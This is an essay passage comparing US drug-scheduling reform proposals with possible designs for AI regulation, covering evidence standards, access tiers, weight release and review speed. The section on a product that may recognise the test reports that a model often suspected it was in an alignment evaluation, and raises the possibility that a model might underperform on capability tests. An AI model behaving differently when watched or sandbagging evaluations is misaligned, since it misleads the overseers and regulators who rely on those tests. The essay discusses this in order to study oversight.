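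## Proposed repairs to drug scheduling, and how far they carry over to AI

Even with a better measure of danger, someone must still decide what to do about it. Recent proposals to repair US drug scheduling mostly concern who should decide, how much evidence they should need, and which controls they should be able to choose from. In a footnote to *Drug Scheduling as Institutional Design*, Lawrence and Pozen (2026) suggest that other scholars study scheduling as a way of regulating things besides drugs. The footnote doesn't mention AI, so applying these proposals to AI models is an inference. Several of the proposals depend on a drug being a fixed substance that moves through a supply chain, which is quite unlike an AI model.

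### Separating science from law enforcement

Marks (2025), in *Separation of Drug Scheduling Powers*, argues that Congress divided the work of scheduling sensibly in 1970 but that the agencies let that division break down. HHS was supposed to answer the scientific and medical questions, while DEA handled law enforcement matters such as how people abuse a drug. In practice, HHS has often deferred to DEA on the science.

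Marks thinks HHS has more power than it uses. Everyone accepts that HHS can stop DEA from controlling a drug at all, but Marks reads the CSA as also letting HHS block a move between schedules. Suppose DEA wanted to move Xanax from Schedule IV to Schedule II. If HHS could only veto control entirely, it would have to free Xanax from control to stop the move. On Marks's reading, HHS could recommend that Xanax stay in Schedule IV, and DEA would have to comply.

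The Justice Department's lawyers rejected that reading in 2024, concluding that HHS's recommendations bind DEA only until formal rulemaking begins. The Regulatory Review's *Who Is Really in Charge of Drug Scheduling?* (2026) describes the opinion as a win for DEA. That is fair on this question, although the lawyers also rejected DEA's five-part test for medical use. Marks replies that HHS makes its recommendations to shape the rulemaking, so a recommendation that stops binding when the rulemaking starts has no real force. But under his reading, nobody could dispute HHS's science at the hearing, so a company that thinks HHS made a mistake would have no good opportunity to say so. A maker of the muscle relaxant carisoprodol raised this complaint, and the head of DEA agreed in 2011.

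In 2018, HHS used its power to block a plan to schedule kratom's main compounds. It considered both the harm kratom might do and the harm a ban might do, such as making users less willing to talk openly to their doctors.

Gillespie and Oliva (2026), replying to Lawrence and Pozen in *Institutional Design, Drug Policy, and the Limits of Abstraction*, also want health officials to supervise scheduling and favour a larger role for FDA. Marks is warier of FDA. The committee that advises it on scheduling consists largely of toxicologists and specialists in side effects, who know a lot about the risks of taking a drug but may know less about the risks of banning it.

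A similar division would help with AI, because a company that runs its own framework both measures the danger and decides how to respond. But HHS can learn a good deal about a drug without its maker's help. Police seize it, hospitals treat people who have taken it, and chemists can make it themselves. Only the developer has an unreleased model, the data on how staff trained it, and most of the test results. Anthropic's redactions in METR's November assessment showed how much this difference matters. A scientific body for AI would therefore need a legal right to see the evidence, because its independence would be of little use without one. It would also have to use that right, unlike HHS, which had the authority to examine MDMA properly in 1984 but mostly corrected DEA's typing errors.

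### How much evidence each direction needs

Marks also accuses DEA of accepting anecdotes as evidence for controlling a drug but not for loosening control. In 1992 the agency dismissed marijuana patients' accounts because "sick people are not objective scientific observers". Three decades later it cited anecdotal reports from the internet when it proposed putting two psychedelic compounds, DOI and DOC, in Schedule I.

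To show that this creates a ratchet, Marks counted the scheduling actions up to the end of 2024:

| Action | Number |
|---|---|
| Added an uncontrolled drug to the schedules | 487 |
| Moved a drug to a stricter schedule | 16 |
| Moved a drug to a looser schedule | 10 |
| Removed a drug from the schedules | 19 |

The figures support him less clearly than he suggests. Officials loosened control of already scheduled drugs 29 times and tightened it 16 times. Additions to the schedules far outnumber removals, but chemists keep inventing drugs, so many additions would be likely even under a fair standard. His best evidence is that, by his count, DEA has moved drugs from Schedule I to a looser schedule only seven times and removed them from control only three times.

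Gillespie and Oliva describe another way control can sustain itself. The DEA treats diversion from legal supplies and use without medical advice as signs of abuse, but scheduling makes both more likely because it restricts the legal supply. AI developers could make the same mistake if they counted every attempt to get past a filter as misuse, since a researcher with a legitimate question may also reword it after a refusal.

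Scholars disagree about where to start repairing drug scheduling. Marks would have Congress require more and better evidence to control a drug, and less to loosen control. Mikos would stop DEA from automatically placing a drug in Schedule I because it has no accepted medical use. According to Vanderbilt Law's *While Marijuana Will Soon Be Rescheduled, the Federal Government's Drug Scheduling System*, he expects that rescheduling marijuana will not help psilocybin, MDMA or LSD, because the barriers that kept marijuana in Schedule I for so long remain. Kreit (2026) argues that two overlooked pieces of historical evidence undermine DEA's definition of medical use. If he is right, judges could correct the definition without waiting for Congress.

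Marks's proposal suits an AI model that runs on its developer's own computers, because the developer can restore a relaxed safeguard or cut off access if people start misusing the model. The proposal doesn't suit a decision to release a model's weights (the trained numbers it runs on), because moving the model to a stricter tier wouldn't affect copies people had already downloaded. Distillation causes a similar problem on a smaller scale, since closing a customer's account won't undo what the customer's own model has already learned.

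For a release of weights, then, it makes sense to demand stronger evidence for loosening than for tightening, because a developer can release a withheld model later but can't undo a release. Withholding weights still hampers outside researchers, who can study a model much more freely when they have them. In the DOI and DOC case, DEA argued that the effect on research was irrelevant and that experts shouldn't testify about it. An AI regulator would do better to hear that evidence, even if it then decided to keep the weights private.

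### Schedules that don't exist yet

Lawrence and Pozen think three problems make drug policy unusually hard. Bans tend to backfire, because demand persists and illegal sellers meet it. Legal sales give companies strong reasons to encourage heavy use and to influence their regulators. And experts can't settle the value judgements involved, such as how much pleasure or religious use should count against a risk of addiction. A remedy for one problem often worsens another. Legalising a drug, for example, reduces the harm of the ban but creates an industry that profits from addiction.

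The CSA gives officials only three basic options: ban a drug, allow it for medical use, or leave it uncontrolled. *The right schedule for marijuana (among other drugs) does not yet exist* (Pozen and Lawrence, 2026) compares this to a multiple-choice question that leaves out the best answer. Schedule III doesn't fit marijuana well because selling the drug for nonmedical use remains a federal crime, and doctors can't write ordinary prescriptions for it unless the FDA approves it. The UN drug treaties have the same gap.

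They would add two schedules. Schedule A would cover very dangerous drugs such as heroin, which people could use lawfully in supervised programmes. Only governments and nonprofit organisations could run these programmes, so nobody would profit from new customers. Schedule B would allow the ordinary sale of drugs such as marijuana, with limits on strength, advertising and lobbying. A company selling a Schedule B drug would have some reason to avoid causing widespread harm, because officials could then move the drug to Schedule A.

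Gillespie and Oliva doubt that new schedules would change much. They ask who would manufacture the Schedule A drugs, and why. They also point out that one precedent for the plan has failed. In 2008 Congress told the Justice Department to create a special registration for doctors who prescribe controlled drugs by video or phone. Eighteen years later, they write, it still doesn't exist in practice. They warn against "layering", or adding categories while leaving the same institutions in control. On their account, a reform is structural if it changes who makes the final decision, what evidence they need, or whether enforcement is the default response.

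Lawrence and Pozen have a partial answer, since they would also take scheduling away from the DEA and widen the criteria. But Congress could adopt the new schedules without those other changes.

Gillespie and Oliva's test is also useful for AI. Anthropic's move to three access tiers in October 2026 let many more people apply, but the change was layering because Anthropic still made every decision by its own criteria. The EU's AI Act changed more because it gave a public authority the final say over which models belong in the top class.

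The argument for more options also carries over to AI. When the US government restricted Anthropic's newest models in June 2026, the company cut off every user. Two months later, it began offering the sort of middle option that had been missing, code scanning in which customers never use the restricted model directly.

Such options work only while somebody controls the supply. Schedules A and B would both attach conditions to a supplier's registration, and a supplier that broke them could lose it. This extends what the CSA already does to keep medicines in what DEA calls "legitimate channels". A developer that hosts its own model can be regulated in the same way, but once it publishes the weights, nobody controls the supply. Copied models can also be copied again, whereas a stolen pill is used up when someone swallows it.

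### Who writes the rules and who applies them

Lawrence and Pozen criticise the CSA heavily but want to keep its basic design, in which Congress writes a few packages of controls and officials decide which drug gets which. They prefer this to a separate law for each drug, partly because a rule that covers many drugs affects many groups, which makes it harder for one industry to dominate the debate.

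Hemp is their main recent example of the alternative. In 2018 Congress legalised the plant and accidentally allowed companies to sell intoxicating drinks and sweets made from it. The new industry then fought for years to keep the loophole, until Congress voted to close it in late 2025.

The design suits AI well. A legislature could take its time deciding what duties each tier carries, since that involves value judgements, and a regulator could sort models into tiers quickly. Companies would also know in advance what a tier would require of them, which Anthropic's own policy left unclear when the company said it had crossed its research threshold. But the protection against lobbying would be weaker, because almost every rule on frontier models would affect the same few developers, whereas the CSA covers more than 500 substances made by many companies. Software companies, researchers and other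 users would have to oppose the developers' lobbying.

Lawrence and Pozen also want a senior politician, preferably the health secretary, to make scheduling decisions personally. They argue that scheduling is unavoidably political and that voters can hold a politician responsible more easily than an agency official. They cite Pozen's finding that the DEA has only ever granted rescheduling petitions filed by drug companies.

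Marijuana soon provided a rough test of this idea. The acting Attorney General issued a rule in April 2026, four months after the president's order and far faster than DEA had ever acted, but without the usual findings or hearing. Lawrence and Pozen accept that political control would make schedules change more often between administrations, but think this would usually be good in a system that hardly changes. AI thresholds, by contrast, already change too often. Anthropic had revised its policy repeatedly in three years, so frequent political revisions might make it even harder for anyone to rely on a threshold.

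Lawrence and Pozen's last repair would open the scheduling process to more people and more kinds of evidence. In 2024 the judge in the marijuana case said of patients who wanted to testify, "we're not going to be doing those." Lawrence and Pozen would weigh social and recreational benefits and the costs of enforcement alongside medical facts. They suggest that panels of randomly chosen citizens could recommend schedules. More than a dozen states already require the bodies that handle money from opioid lawsuits to include people with personal experience of addiction or similar problems.

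Citizens could reasonably help decide how much risk from AI is acceptable, or which uses deserve special access, but they would be less useful for judging whether a model can help make a weapon. Counting benefits when classifying a model is also risky, because the developer would have the most evidence of how useful its product is and the strongest reason to exaggerate it. A regulator would limit that influence by leaving benefits out of the danger rating and weighing them when it chooses safeguards.

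### A product that changes and may recognise the test

Heroin is the same molecule it was in 1970, so an old study of its chemistry still applies, even though scientists may learn more about it and dealers may mix it with other things. An AI model can gain abilities after its evaluation, through further training or new tools, so an old evaluation may not describe the current model even if the name is the same.

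Marks's proposal to make scientific findings binding throughout a case would work less well for AI. A finding about a molecule will usually still be true when the case ends, but a finding about a model may be out of date. An AI regulator would need to classify a particular version with particular tools, and require a new test after a substantial change. It would also have to define "substantial" carefully. Retesting after every small update would waste evaluators' time, but too loose a definition would let a developer make a big change in small steps.

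A model may also recognise that somebody is testing it. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered, in 96% of cases, that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as its developers intend. This doesn't prove that the model behaved differently as a result, but it makes good behaviour in the test weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere. In a test of ability, a model that suspected the test's purpose might perform below its best, and its developer could then place it in too low a tier.

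Patients in drug trials may similarly report feeling better because they know they took the medicine, so researchers usually don't tell them which treatment they received. AI evaluators can try to make a test look like ordinary work, though the 96% figure suggests that this is hard.

Another answer is to rely less on tests done before release. Gillespie and Oliva note that the FDA continues to monitor medicines after approving them and uses evidence from outside controlled trials. In 2019, it required new warnings on opioid labels after reports of harm, including suicide, among patients who stopped taking the drugs too suddenly. Developers could similarly study records of how people use their models, as long as they protected users' privacy, but they have no such records for copies that people run on their own machines. Monitoring after release is also a poor safeguard against a harm that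 could be catastrophic the first time it occurs.

### Ten doublings in a three-year review

Speed is the difference that causes most trouble for the drug model. METR measures AI progress by the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that a model can complete half the time. In November 2026 it reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* that this length was doubling about every 3.6 months on tasks that mostly involve software. A three-year review, about as long as DEA waited for HHS to evaluate the animal sedative xylazine, would last for

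36 months ÷ 3.6 months = 10 doublings,

and ten doublings multiply the length of task by 2¹⁰, or 1,024.

The table applies the same calculation to shorter procedures.

| Procedure | Time | Doublings | Growth in task length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice before temporary scheduling | 1 month | 0.3 | 1.2 times |
| Interim rule for a newly approved drug | 3 months | 0.8 | 1.8 times |
| Wait before an EU provider can request reassessment | 6 months | 1.7 | 3.2 times |
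| Temporary scheduling order | 2 years | 6.7 | About 100 times |
| Three-year review | 3 years | 10 | 1,024 times |

In November 2026, the best public models could already manage tasks of up to 27 hours. Ten more doublings over three years would bring that to about 27,600 hours, or nearly 14 years of full-time work. The trend could slow well before then, so this is not a forecast. But even if the doubling time were twice as long, three years would bring five doublings, a 32-fold increase. Task length also doesn't measure danger, and a model could get much better at software without getting better at biology. Still, a regulator that took three years to classify a model would probably finish long after its developer had replaced it.

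Marks would speed up drug hearings by limiting them to nonscientific questions, but even a hearing of several months would be slow for AI. It would help more to separate setting a standard from applying it. Officials could spend a year deciding what counts as significant help with a biological weapon, with public hearings and citizen panels if they wanted them, but they would then need to apply that standard to each new model within weeks. The CSA's 90-day procedure for newly approved medicines is a better precedent than an ordinary scheduling case, because DEA classifies the drug first and hears objections afterwards.

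Reviewing a class of models together would also save time, because what evaluators learned about one model would help them assess the next. Class-wide review would carry some of the risk of the fentanyl class ban, so renewing the classification should require new evidence.

### Is drug law too flawed to learn from?

Some readers will object that US drug law is a terrible model for anything. Police made more than eight million marijuana arrests in the 2000s alone. Lawrence and Pozen connect the CSA with mass incarceration and the subordination of Black and brown communities, and they call its reign disastrous. The law's central term, "abuse", carries a moral judgement as well as a medical one. On this view, drug schedules mainly reflect whom politicians wanted to punish, so they offer few lessons for sorting technologies by risk.

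Lawrence and Pozen offer a partial defence of scheduling. The original CSA treated crack and powder cocaine identically. Congress introduced the gap in sentences through separate laws in 1986 and 1988, during a panic about crack, and large racial disparities in arrests and convictions followed. Lawrence and Pozen argue that such panics have often shaped laws about a single drug, and that general schedules reduce their influence. But this doesn't clear the schedules of blame, since marijuana was in Schedule I during all those arrests, and Lawrence and Pozen themselves say that the existing schedules have led to racialised enforcement.

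The objection does rule out some comparisons. Addiction keeps demand for drugs high whatever the law says, and the threat of prison gives dealers a reason to hide what they sell. An AI company facing a fine or a reporting duty is in a very different position, so the failure of drug prohibition is weak evidence that limits on AI would fail. Regulators should also need much more proof before exposing someone to prison than before asking a company to run more tests.

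Other lessons don't depend on punishment. DEA changed its definition of medical use in the middle of a case, HHS approved an analysis it had hardly examined, and FDA had no written procedure for choosing between two tests. These would have been bad practices even if the only penalty had been a small fine. The hydrocodone and production quota disputes were mainly about lawful medicines, and they arose from poor measurements and slow decisions. AI regulators could easily repeat these mistakes even if their rules carried no criminal penalties.

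The reformers' proposals would also make drug law more like existing AI regulation. Pozen's *Two Paths to Drug Reform* (2026) describes the new schedules as replacing criminal controls on drug offenders with administrative controls on drug markets. AI rules in the EU and California already place duties on companies and enforce them with fines. That could change if, for instance, legislators made it a crime to possess a powerful model's weights, because ordinary users could then be prosecuted for files on their computers.

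AI rules can also single out groups of people, even without criminal penalties. The June 2026 restriction on Anthropic's models applied to foreign nationals regardless of what they wanted to use the models for. A regulator that sorted users by nationality instead of by what they did would be repeating one of the worst practices of drug enforcement.
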